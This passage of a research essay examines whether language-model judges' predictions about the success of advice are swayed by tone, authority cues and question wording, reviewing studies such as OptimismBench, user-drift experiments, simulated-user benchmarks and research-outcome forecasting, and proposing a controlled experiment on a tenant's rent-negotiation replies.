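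An overall impression can influence a judgment more when facts are missing. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect, in which people use their impression to fill in things they don't know, from a strong one that distorts even what they can plainly see. The weak effect could be enough to change a forecast about the tenant, because the judge has to guess how long it takes to let a property locally.

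Experiments on persuasion also suggest that ambiguity matters. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), people judging an ambiguous message on an important task thought carefully about the arguments, but the source's credibility biased their thinking. Marioriyad and colleagues offer mixed evidence from language-model judges. Swapping labels shifted verdicts by an average of about 23 points on creative writing and 18 on factual questions, which fits the idea that vaguer tasks leave more room for bias. But date labels had less effect on creative writing for at least five of the six judges. Literary quality is also vague in a different way from a landlord's decision, which has a definite answer that nobody knows yet.

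There is a good case for the opposite result. To predict what the landlord will do, a judge has to consider the cost of an empty flat, the chance of finding another tenant and the terms of the offer. The adviser's tone affects none of these, so a judge that works through them may notice that all four replies lead to the same offer. A judge asked only to score the reply for general helpfulness does not have to do this analysis.

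Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself is highly certain. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested a small Qwen model with and without reasoning before its verdict. Reasoning raised its consistency from 73.9% to 83.5% when the researchers padded the worse answer, and from 86.6% to 91.8% when they added a claim about majority opinion. When they added labels such as "Human Expert", reasoning raised average consistency slightly but lowered it from 85.7% to 83.7% on the hardest chat questions.

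In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management decisions designed to reveal biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning, and biases did not reliably decline as the models used more reasoning tokens. GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens at every reasoning setting above zero, so this was a weak test of longer reasoning in that model. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five relevant questions, though five is too few for a firm conclusion (p = 0.057).

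A judge may also examine the substance of advice and then disregard it. Chaiken (1980) describes a route to persuasion in which people accept a message's conclusion because of its source, without necessarily accepting or even absorbing its arguments. The Claude judges that Brown and colleagues tested deferred to a false expert note even after collecting the right evidence.

The bias is most likely larger when the judge lacks the facts it needs to work out the consequences of the advice. This is an inference from studies of other tasks. Judges usually lack those facts when the advice is about everyday matters.

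### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would start with records of tenants who made the offer that the four replies recommend. Researchers would take half of the cases from areas where landlords mostly accepted and half from areas where they mostly refused, so the same recommendation would be good advice in one half and poor advice in the other. For each case, they would show the judge one of the four replies, chosen at random, in a fresh conversation and ask it to estimate the chance of a smaller increase.

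*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) uses similar controls to study advice that language models give. Its prompts keep the person, the decision and the odds the same, but describe the odds as either a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure. The test of judges would also need to vary what the prompt says about uptake, meaning whether the tenant acts on the advice. In half of the trials, the prompt would state that the tenant sent the offer, and in the other half only that the tenant received the reply. The table shows how the assertive version's prediction should differ from the plain version's if tone affects only belief or only expected uptake.

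| What the judge knows | Quality of the advice | If tone affects only belief | If tone affects only expected uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant sent the offer | Good | Higher | No change |
| The tenant sent the offer | Poor | Higher | No change |
| The tenant received the reply | Good | Higher | Higher |
| The tenant received the reply | Poor | Higher | Lower |

The first two rows isolate belief, and the last row separates the two effects most clearly. The predictions in the uptake column are valid only if the judge can tell good advice from poor, so the prompt should include the local letting time. Repeating the trials without the letting time would test whether the bias increases when facts are missing.

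Including poor advice also helps distinguish an unbiased language-model judge from one that ignores everything. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT predicted how many of 25 judges would uphold a decision on appeal. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant was and which outcome precedent favoured. GPT predicted 18 votes in three of the four conditions and 17 in the other. Sympathy, which was irrelevant, hardly changed its predictions, but neither did precedent.

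To find out whether the bias carries over to the prediction unchanged, grows or shrinks, researchers would ask the same judge, in separate conversations, how likely each version of the advice is to be right. They could estimate g₁ and g₀ by telling the judge outright that the flat would stand empty for six weeks or for three days. They would then multiply the change in c by g₁ − g₀ to get the expected change in the prediction, and compare it with the actual change.

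The reply's wording might also change how the judge pictures the tenant. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that changing the treatment in a simulated experiment can change the implied user, so that the two conditions in effect involve different people. For example, an assertive reply might suggest a more confident tenant who negotiates better, which would alter g₁, g₀ and b. The paper recommends specifying the user's relevant traits and checking an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. Here, the prompt could give the tenant's age, income and negotiating experience, and the researchers could check whether the judge's guess at another fact, such as how long the tenant has lived there, varies with the reply's tone.

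Researchers could use the recorded outcomes to check the judge's predictions for cases where the tenant sent the offer, but not to learn how many tenants would act on each version. To learn that, they would have to give the versions to people at random and record what they do. Giving real tenants advice that will probably cost them money would be hard to justify, but an experiment with small stakes, like the one with photographs, could measure how often people follow both good and poor advice.

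## Predictions of success without a known outcome

No published study appears to have measured carry-over directly. In several recent studies, language models made related predictions, such as whether a student would pass an exam or whether a change to a website would help its users. Nobody recorded what happened afterwards, so these studies can show what changes a prediction but not whether it was right.

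### Hearsay and greetings

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested whether a model changes its estimate less when new information is presented as hearsay. In the paper's opening example, the ground is wet and people are holding umbrellas, so it has probably rained. News of a water-splashing festival nearby should lower that probability. In the experiment, a model estimated the probability of a conclusion with and without one such extra sentence. The prompt introduced the sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

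The main tests covered 15 combinations of model and set-up. In all of them, the new information moved estimates in the expected direction, by an average of 16 to 29 points. The hearsay wording made this movement 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of the 15. Some reduction is reasonable, because an anonymous report is weaker evidence than something the reader has learned. But in seven combinations, hearsay also made estimates move in the wrong direction more often, which caution about the source does not explain.

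The tenant's fourth reply does the opposite and cites a named journal for a claim that the other replies make without one. Jhang's result makes it plausible that the citation would lead a judge to give the claim more weight, though the experiment didn't involve advice.

Carry-over can be hard to measure when models are asked for a single probability, because they often answer at the very end of the scale, and an estimate of 100% cannot rise. When Jhang asked for five possible estimates with a weight on each, these extreme answers became rarer in every combination, but in most combinations the estimates also responded less to the new information.

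A greeting can change a model's prediction of whether a user will rely on an answer. Wang and Hu added "I'm happy to help!" to the start of the answers they showed to simulated users. The rate at which three small models relied on the answers changed by 3 to 9 points, while a fourth never relied on any answer. The greeting is a surface cue, since it has no bearing on whether an answer is correct, but the experiment didn't measure what happened after the simulated users relied on the answers.

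### Separate estimates of success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested whether models favour good outcomes when they estimate probabilities. They wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. In one, a student has attended most classes before a final exam but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes and, in a separate conversation, the probability that the student does not pass. The two estimates should add up to 100%.

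The score for each scenario is

$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-)$$

where s⁺ is the estimate for success and s⁻ the estimate for failure, both in per cent. The paper calls a positive average optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By this rule, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. In matched comparisons of base models with their chat versions, the score fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs.

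The label does not follow from the score, as removing the brackets shows:

$$s^+ - (100 - s^-) = s^+ + s^- - 100$$

Success and failure play the same part in this sum, so swapping the two estimates leaves the score unchanged.

| Estimate for success | Estimate for failure | Score | Label under the paper's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 35 | +15 | Optimistic |
| 35 | 80 | +15 | Optimistic |
| 70 | 15 | −15 | Pessimistic |
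| 15 | 70 | −15 | Pessimistic |

A model in the second row predicts failure but still counts as optimistic. The third row is the paper's opening example, in which a model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Cho and Koshiyama reasonably present the missing 15 points as a sign of distortion, but their rule classifies this model as pessimistic.

A positive score means that a model gives a higher probability to an outcome when the question names it. The paper publishes average estimates for six models from a smaller set of runs, so readers can examine success and failure separately. The last column below averages the success estimate with 100 minus the failure estimate.

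| Model | Success | Failure | Score | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

On the combined figure, the six models are within about five points of each other. Haiku and Gemini Pro, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimistic, predict success slightly less often than Sonnet, which they call pessimistic. They also say that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both outcomes together and that this is not directional optimism, yet they still count it among the 14 optimistic models.

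The combined figure also can't show whether the models are too optimistic or too pessimistic. All six would be too optimistic if 30% of such students, shops and exercise plans succeeded in real life, and too pessimistic if 60% did. The scenarios are invented, so there is no true rate, and the researchers did not collect human estimates for comparison. They conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities, but this assumes that success should average 50%.

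The inflation still matters for judging advice, because an evaluator will usually ask whether the advice will work. Averaged over the scenarios, GPT-5.4-mini gives success a 57% chance when asked about success and an implied 44% when asked about failure. A judge with this bias would look optimistic simply because of the question's wording. The bias should largely cancel out when comparing the tenant's four replies, since the question is the same for each. Asking about both outcomes would give a further check. If the assertive reply raises the estimate for a smaller increase and lowers the estimate for the full 10%, the judge really does predict a better result. If it raises both, the tone has only strengthened the judge's bias toward whichever outcome is in the question.

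Models did not show this inconsistency when the scenario included the answer. On 15 control questions, such as the chance of admission to a programme that accepts 25% of applicants, every model repeated the correct figure and the average score was zero. A judge given the rate at which local landlords accept such offers might also make fewer errors, though applying a rate to a particular landlord is much harder than copying a number.

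### One added sentence

Cho and Koshiyama also added a sentence to the scenarios and measured how far the estimates moved. For a start-up, the sentence might be that the founder has ten years of industry experience, or that the founder has never run a start-up. A favourable sentence raised GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet's estimates by 13 to 15 points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10.

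The founder's experience is evidence, though the paper describes its effect on the forecast as framing. Experienced founders may well succeed more often, and a forecaster who ignored the sentence would miss relevant information. The paper's other examples also contain evidence, such as a start-up whose expenses are rising almost as fast as its revenue. For the tenant, an equivalent sentence would be that the landlord already has two empty flats in the building, whereas "without question" adds no such evidence.

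The result is still useful for comparison. If an assertive tone raised a judge's forecast by 13 points, it would have as much effect as a relevant fact about the person.

Another of the paper's tests comes closer to testing a surface cue. The researchers described the same situation as happening to "a person", to "you" or to a close friend who asks for advice, and the two tested models' estimates changed by less than two points. The researchers take this as evidence that the models weren't giving better odds to please the user. The result also shows that some wording changes barely affect a forecast, although these changed the description of the person, not the advice.

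Forecasts do not always follow the evidence. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models evidence that became stronger in steps, so the estimates should have moved steadily in one direction. In English, between 28% and 33% of the comparisons went the wrong way. A researcher who saw a forecast rise by a few points after one assertive reply would need many more cases to tell whether the cause was bias or this inconsistency.

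### Different questions and a warning

In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama replaced the request for a probability with two other questions. They asked how strongly the model would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. They also asked how important the opportunities and risks were. Llama 3.3 scored +13.1 on probabilities, −69.6 on recommendations and +36.6 on importance. Six of the seven models had negative recommendation scores, and all seven had positive importance scores.

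The paper interprets these results as caution when recommending and optimism when weighing opportunities. But both scores use the same formula, so they have the same flaw. Llama's −69.6 means its ratings for the action and the alternative added up to only about 30 out of a possible 200. A cautious adviser would rate the alternative highly, but Llama gave both low ratings. Rating both low can be consistent. In one scenario, a council can either approve a bike-lane plan as it stands or shelve it for further study, and a sensible adviser might prefer to approve an amended plan.

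The importance score is even harder to interpret. Opportunities and risks can both be important, so their ratings need not add up to 100. The paper also describes the method in two ways, as a rating from 0 to 100 and as a list of three factors that the model labels positive, negative or neutral.

The change of sign shows that the form of the question matters a great deal, so a judge's enthusiasm for advice cannot be treated as a forecast. This limits *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, an experiment that describes the same odds as a gain or a loss. Its models gave a recommendation and ratings of risk, actionability and confidence from 1 to 5, but no probability, because the prompt had already supplied one.

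Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones. Its average estimate fell only from 49.5 to 46.0. The paper describes this drop as about a third of the model's score of +10, but the effect on the score depends on which estimates fell. If the success and failure estimates each dropped by 3.6 points, the score would drop by 7.2. A model that followed the warning properly would lower its estimates for success and raise those for failure, which might not change the average. The small change in the average is therefore weak evidence about optimism in either direction.

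### Judging whether a recommendation would help

Some judges already predict the effect of following advice. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users of ten British banking and fashion websites. The simulated users tried to find a credit card, a returns policy or a pair of cotton trousers, and a model then used their experiences to write recommendations for the site. GPT-5.4 judged whether carrying out each recommendation would "non-trivially improve" that kind of user's experience.

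Three people with experience in software teams judged 43 of the recommendations. GPT-5.4, given the same instructions, approved 43% of the recommendations that the people had rejected. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore added an instruction to "BE VERY HARSH" and to answer no unless three human annotators would all agree.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The instruction raised the judge's kappa with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48. If chance agreement is about one half, the judge matched the majority on about two more of the 43 recommendations. GPT-5.5, which the researchers tried later, reached 0.59.

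Agreement among the three people was 0.72, but this figure seems to have been calculated after they debated their verdicts. When they first rated the recommendations independently, their agreement was only 0.38 on a related measure. Predicting whether a change will help users is evidently hard for people too. The human verdicts are also forecasts, since nobody measured whether real visitors found the sites easier to use after the changes.

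The harsh instruction did not make approval rates consistent across judge models. On a larger set of 255 recommendations, GPT-5.4 approved 45% and GPT-5.5 approved 64%, though both ranked the competing systems in the same order. Judges may therefore be fairly reliable at comparing sources of advice, while their estimates of how often the advice works depend heavily on the model used.

Each recommendation in the study had a priority label, a possible surface cue that the judge was told to ignore. GPT-5.4 approved 78% of the high-priority recommendations, 40% of the medium ones and 3% of the low ones. The labels may have been accurate, since human raters also favoured high-priority recommendations. Swapping labels between recommendations would show whether a claim of importance changes the predicted benefit.

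*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) also asks a judge about consequences, including whether following advice could lead to injury, arrest or death, or to punishment by the user's family, employer or community. The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, must first quote the parts of the user's message that show what limits their options. It then rates harm using a full description of the user's situation, much of which the message leaves out. Its kappa with annotators from the user's region was 0.81. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the website study, but the higher agreement is consistent with the idea that judges predict consequences better when they have the relevant facts.

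### The person the judge imagines

Changing the advice can also change the user that a language model imagines, because the model infers missing facts from the rest of the prompt. *The Illusion of Intervention* illustrates this with two health coaches who talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. The model may play a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and someone less active if the coach discusses it in general terms. If the less active man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please. The paper calls this change in the simulated user "user drift".

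In simplified form, the predicted outcome is

$$E[Y \mid a, L] = \sum_x E[Y \mid a, x, L]\,P(x \mid a, L)$$

where Y is the outcome, a the version of the advice, L the traits stated in the prompt and x the traits it leaves out. In a real randomised experiment, the final term would be P(x | L), because chance decides who receives which version. User drift makes it depend on a as well.

Suppose the tenant has sent the offer, and the chance of a smaller increase is then 70% for experienced negotiators and 40% for inexperienced ones. If half of all tenants are experienced, the average chance is 55% for both the assertive and the hedged reply. But suppose the judge estimates a 70% chance that the tenant is experienced when the reply is assertive, and a 40% chance when it is hedged. The predictions become 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 = 61% and 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52%. The nine-point gap is carry-over,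 but it comes from the judge's estimates of the tenant's experience, not from a higher rating of the advice or a higher estimate of uptake.

The drift could also favour the hedged reply. An adviser might speak firmly to someone timid and add qualifications for someone knowledgeable, so a judge might imagine a more knowledgeable user receiving the hedged reply. People also often hedge when a case is difficult, so a judge might infer from "perhaps" and "possibly" that the landlord has plenty of applicants. These are inferences, because the paper tested models playing users, not models judging advice.

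In one of its experiments, an assistant spoke either positively or negatively about a book or film, and a simulated user said how likely they were to read or watch it. In separate branches of the conversation, the researchers asked the user about traits that the chat should not affect, such as race, citizenship and political party. They measured the drift as half the sum of the absolute gaps between the proportions giving each answer. If a judge guessed that the tenant had lived in the flat for over five years in 60% of assertive trials and 45% of hedged ones, the drift would be 0.15. Chance alone produces some drift in a small sample.

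Most of the six models showed clear drift, though two of the weaker ones showed little in the film test. Stating more of the user's traits often reduced the drift, but in a related survey experiment, adding general details such as region, income, education and marital status increased it for several models. Adding answers to questions about the topic usually reduced it, although this had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B in the conversations. For the tenant, this suggests that stating how often they have negotiated a lease would help more than stating their income.

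### Agreeable simulated people

A judge could also forecast the tenant's result by simulating the negotiation, but the prediction would then depend on how realistic the simulated landlord is. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared group chats simulated by eight models with human conversations. The simulated messages were more positive and contained fewer words of disagreement and negation. Reasoning models were less positive than the others, and OpenAI's o3 did not differ from people on one of the two human datasets. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, the tone became more positive as groups grew beyond five participants.

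Preference data may partly explain why the simulated people were agreeable. In two large collections of rated answers, Bian and colleagues found that the preferred answers were more positive in tone than the rejected ones. This correlation does not show that training on those answers caused the agreeableness.

A positive tone is also different from a favourable outcome. A landlord can thank the tenant warmly for the offer and still insist on the full 10%, and sentiment-scoring software would rate that message as positive. The simulated groups chatted without any conflict of interest, while a landlord who accepts the offer gives up rent.

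Studies of simulated customers measure success more directly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that software agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. The simulated users gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users can overestimate or underestimate how often agents succeed with people. On one group of tasks, agents succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users but only 39% with people in the United States. On the hardest tasks, agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 31% of the time with people. An instruction to be harsher might correct the overestimates, but it would make the underestimates worse.

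## Predictions compared with what happened

The invented scenarios in OptimismBench have no real result, so they cannot show whether a forecast was too high. Other researchers have compared predictions with records of what people did or what an experiment found. Such a comparison can reveal a judge that is too hopeful about all advice, or one that is more hopeful about advice in a certain style. For tenants who have already sent the offer, a short formula keeps these errors apart:

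$$\hat{p} = p + \alpha + \beta s$$

Here p̂ is the judge's average prediction of a smaller increase, p is the share of tenants who got one, and s is 1 for the assertive reply and 0 for the plain one. α is how much the judge over-predicts for every reply, and β is how much the assertive tone adds to that. If half the tenants succeed and the judge predicts 60% after the plain reply and 65% after the assertive one, α is 10 points and β is 5 points. A study needs real outcomes to measure α and two versions of the same advice to measure β.

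### Which research idea worked better

A research proposal recommends something to try, and an experiment then shows whether it works. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. A language model summarised each idea and was told to leave out any results. The model under test then predicted which idea would win on more of the original paper's benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the tested models' training data ended.

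These comparisons could reveal an effect of style but not a general tendency to over-predict success, because one idea in each pair has to win and overestimating both equally does not change which one a judge picks.

GPT-4.1 picked the right idea in 51.9% of pairs, even with a search tool that found and summarised related papers. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, but their scoring rule makes that hard to establish. They ran each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a follow-up study, uses the same rule and puts random guessing at 25%. A model that chose at random but kept its choice after the swap would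 score 50%. GPT-4.1 was therefore near chance only if it almost always gave the same answer in both orders. If it gave the same answer for 80% of pairs, for example, it was right on about 65% of those.

The search tool improved GPT-4.1's predictions when it supplied summaries of full papers, but made them worse when it supplied only abstracts. On 600 of the pairs, the model scored 42.0% without the tool, 38.8% with abstracts of related papers and 53.0% with the summaries. With abstracts alone, it tended to favour older ideas.

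Training on past results made a much larger difference. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0% after training on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners. It scored only about 48%, no gain, when trained to write out its reasoning before answering, perhaps because a model that predicts poorly also writes poor reasoning to learn from.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs, no better than chance, even though the questions were in their own field. The trained system was right on 29. The margin is small, but the system had to pass the order-swapping test and the researchers did not have to. If experts' approval is such a poor predictor of whether a proposal will work, a judge that has learned to match human approval may not forecast well either.

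### Famous laboratories and longer descriptions

Wen and colleagues tested whether the trained system relied on superficial features by adding the names of ten famous laboratories, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of the losing ideas. The system's accuracy would have dropped noticeably if the names had influenced its predictions, but it did not. Of the experiments described so far, this one comes closest to measuring carry-over, because only an authority cue changes and the prediction concerns a real result.

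It shares two weaknesses with the experiments on invented citations: the names appeared only on losing ideas, and the researchers counted only correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of length without editing the descriptions. They compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the winner had the longer description with its accuracy on pairs where the loser did, and found a slight bias towards longer descriptions. Complicated methods take longer to describe, so the bias may be towards complicated methods as much as towards longer text.

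They also had a language model suggest features that the system might favour, and kept 289. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% of the time otherwise. The figures were 77.9% and 70.6% for detailed, technical descriptions rather than concise ones, and 79.7% and 73.8% for advanced mathematics. These gaps do not prove bias, because a forecaster who rightly gives weight to a useful feature will also do worse when the winning idea has less of it.

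All of these tests used the trained system. Wen and colleagues report none for GPT-4.1 before training, the version that resembles an ordinary judge, so we can't tell whether training on outcomes removed a bias toward famous names or GPT-4.1 never had one. There is some reason to expect training to help, because a system that relies on an uninformative cue will make avoidable mistakes on the training pairs and learn from them, while an ordinary judge gets no such correction.

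### A smaller model trained on more results

Mule and colleagues built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and asked about one benchmark at a time. They trained Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, and compared it with GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Main test (language processing) | Newer papers in other fields |
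|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B before training, with reasoning | 25.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on results | 77.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on results, with reasoning | 71.4 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5 with the most reasoning | 61.1 | 46.0 |

The small model beat GPT-5 by 16 points in the field it had trained on, but the two were level in other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties. Both models scored lower on the second test, probably partly because it includes close pairs that the main test leaves out. The second test is also the better test of forecasting because it uses only papers from 2024 onwards, while the main test includes older results that the models could have seen during their original training.

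GPT-5's 61.1% is well above random guessing, so an untrained judge can forecast to some extent. A good forecaster should find pairs easier when the gap in results is larger, but GPT-5 was right on 61.9% of pairs with the smallest gap and 56.0% of those with the largest. The model trained on results improved from 70.9% to 84.6%. Only 91 pairs had the largest gap, so GPT-5's apparent decline may be chance. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and current models may do better.

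Mule and colleagues also had a language model reword each winning idea. The trained models' accuracy barely changed, which suggests that they were not relying on particular wording. But the paraphrases were neutral, and an experiment on confidence would need versions that sounded more certain or more polished. The tests of wording, length and publication date covered only trained models.

The untrained models were tested on only one surface feature, order, and the small ones did badly. An untrained Qwen3-8B scored 3.6% in the other fields, far below random guessing, as happens when a model nearly always chooses by position.

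One of the trained models made good predictions but gave poor reasons for them. Its explanations became shorter during training, and it eventually justified some choices by calling an idea "more recent" when neither description contained a date. A judge's stated reasons can therefore reveal little about how it makes its forecasts, even when the forecasts are fairly accurate. Marioriyad and colleagues similarly found that judges' explanations left out the source labels that had influenced them.

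### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of research ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The study assigned each idea at random to one of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

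The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The effectiveness score given before the experiments was a prediction of how well the idea would work.

| Score | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

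Raters overestimated the effectiveness of the AI-written ideas by almost two points and were about right, on average, for the human ones. Poorer execution probably doesn't explain this gap, because reviewers gave the two groups nearly the same scores for code quality and for how faithfully the researchers had followed the idea. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones on every measure, but with only 43 projects those differences could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that scores fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

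The raters in both rounds were people, so the study does not measure how a language-model judge would have scored the ideas. It shows over-prediction only for the AI ideas. It cannot show whether style was responsible, because nobody rewrote human ideas in the AI system's style or AI ideas in a human style. The AI ideas may have read more persuasively, or they may have contained proposals that sound promising and seldom work. If presentation was part of the cause, a judge trained on this kind of rating would learn to over-predict in the same way.

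Wen and colleagues had their trained system predict whether each of 33 unpublished ideas, apparently from the same projects, would beat an existing method. It was right on 21, but this result is hard to judge without knowing how many of the ideas succeeded. If most failed, always predicting that the existing method would win could have done as well.

### Advice that people followed

A randomised trial can test the effects of personal advice by comparing people who received it with people who did not. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran such a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. The finding in *Tailored to you* that people say they follow AI advice on health, careers and relationships comes from this trial. Most participants discussed a problem in one of those areas with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked to it about hobbies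 and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, whose conversations also included suggestions. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

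Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 worse than the control group, who had talked about hobbies (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 worse). At the follow-up they scored 0.02 worse (interval 0.07 worse to 0.04 better). Participants with a personalised adviser scored 0.05 better at the follow-up than those without one, but no better than the control group.

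Participants who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't, but the equivalent gap in the control group, who had talked about hobbies, was 0.17. The gap in the advice groups is therefore not evidence that the advice helped. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change something in their lives. Followers also rated the advice about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better, and this gap was the same in the control group. Hindsight feedback from users can make advice look effective even when a randomised comparison finds no benefit.

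General well-being is a broad measure. Someone who gets a smaller rent increase might be no happier three weeks later, so the trial does not show that the advice failed to solve the problems people raised. The trial also compares advice on personal problems with suggestions about hobbies rather than with no advice.

A language model screened every reply in the trial for harm, and after checking the flagged replies the researchers estimated that only 0.09% were potentially harmful. Almost all the advice was sound by that standard, yet it did no more for participants' well-being than a conversation about hobbies. A judge that read the transcripts and predicted lasting gains from the advice would have been wrong on average. But nobody asked a language model to predict well-being, so the trial can't show that a judge would over-predict it.

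The trial provides a little evidence on how style affects whether people follow advice. The length of the chatbot's messages did not differ between participants who followed the advice and those who did not. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them. The researchers did not vary message length or flattery, and they warn that users shape these conversations. A user who is keen to act may also prompt more flattery.

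### Predicted effort and real effort

Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, asked language models for predictions about people receiving help from a health app. They had records from four earlier studies, three on preparing to quit smoking and one on mental well-being, each with 1,710 to 5,199 observations. For one smoking study, for example, they asked the model to imagine being a user with a certain level of motivation and confidence who received a message from a human coach, and to predict how much effort that user would put into the next activity, from 0 to 10. Human raters made the same kind of prediction from the same descriptions.

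The best of the five language models were about as accurate as the human raters, but 40 to 200 real observations of each type of support were enough to produce better estimates than any of the models or the raters. Predictions were worst in the study of persuasive messages, where only one model beat the rule of always predicting the average effort, and the human raters did worse than that rule. Rewording the instructions to the model also noticeably changed the results, so any single set of predictions could be misleading.

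Albers and colleagues measured the size of each error but not its direction, so their results don't show whether the models tended to over-predict. If a user's real effort was 6, predictions of 4 and 8 count as equally wrong. In one example they print, Llama 3.3 70B predicts an effort of 8 for a user with middling motivation and confidence, on the grounds that the activity and the coach's message could both be encouraging. That prediction seems optimistic, but they don't report the user's real effort beside it, and a single example is weak evidence of a pattern.

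The study of persuasive messages could provide more direct evidence on authority. Its app chose between appeals to authority, consensus and commitment, help with planning, and no persuasion. The researchers know how much effort real users made after each type of message, and they asked language models to predict it. They could check whether the models overestimate how much an appeal to authority increases effort compared with no persuasion, but they do not report results for authority separately. That comparison would still measure how hard people try after a message, which is closer to whether they follow advice than to whether the advice is good.

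### Simulated patients and real ones

The clearest evidence of over-prediction comes from a medical experiment that used simulated people instead of a direct forecast. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden and severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

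The researchers also gave each description directly to the language models and ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient and consulted one of the same assistants.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with an assistant | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people with an assistant | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

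Simulated patients chose the right action at least 13 percentage points more often than real people, and named a relevant condition at least 26 percentage points more often. The control group was about as good as the people with assistants at choosing an action and better at naming conditions. A researcher who relied on the simulation would have expected people to do much better with the assistants than they did.

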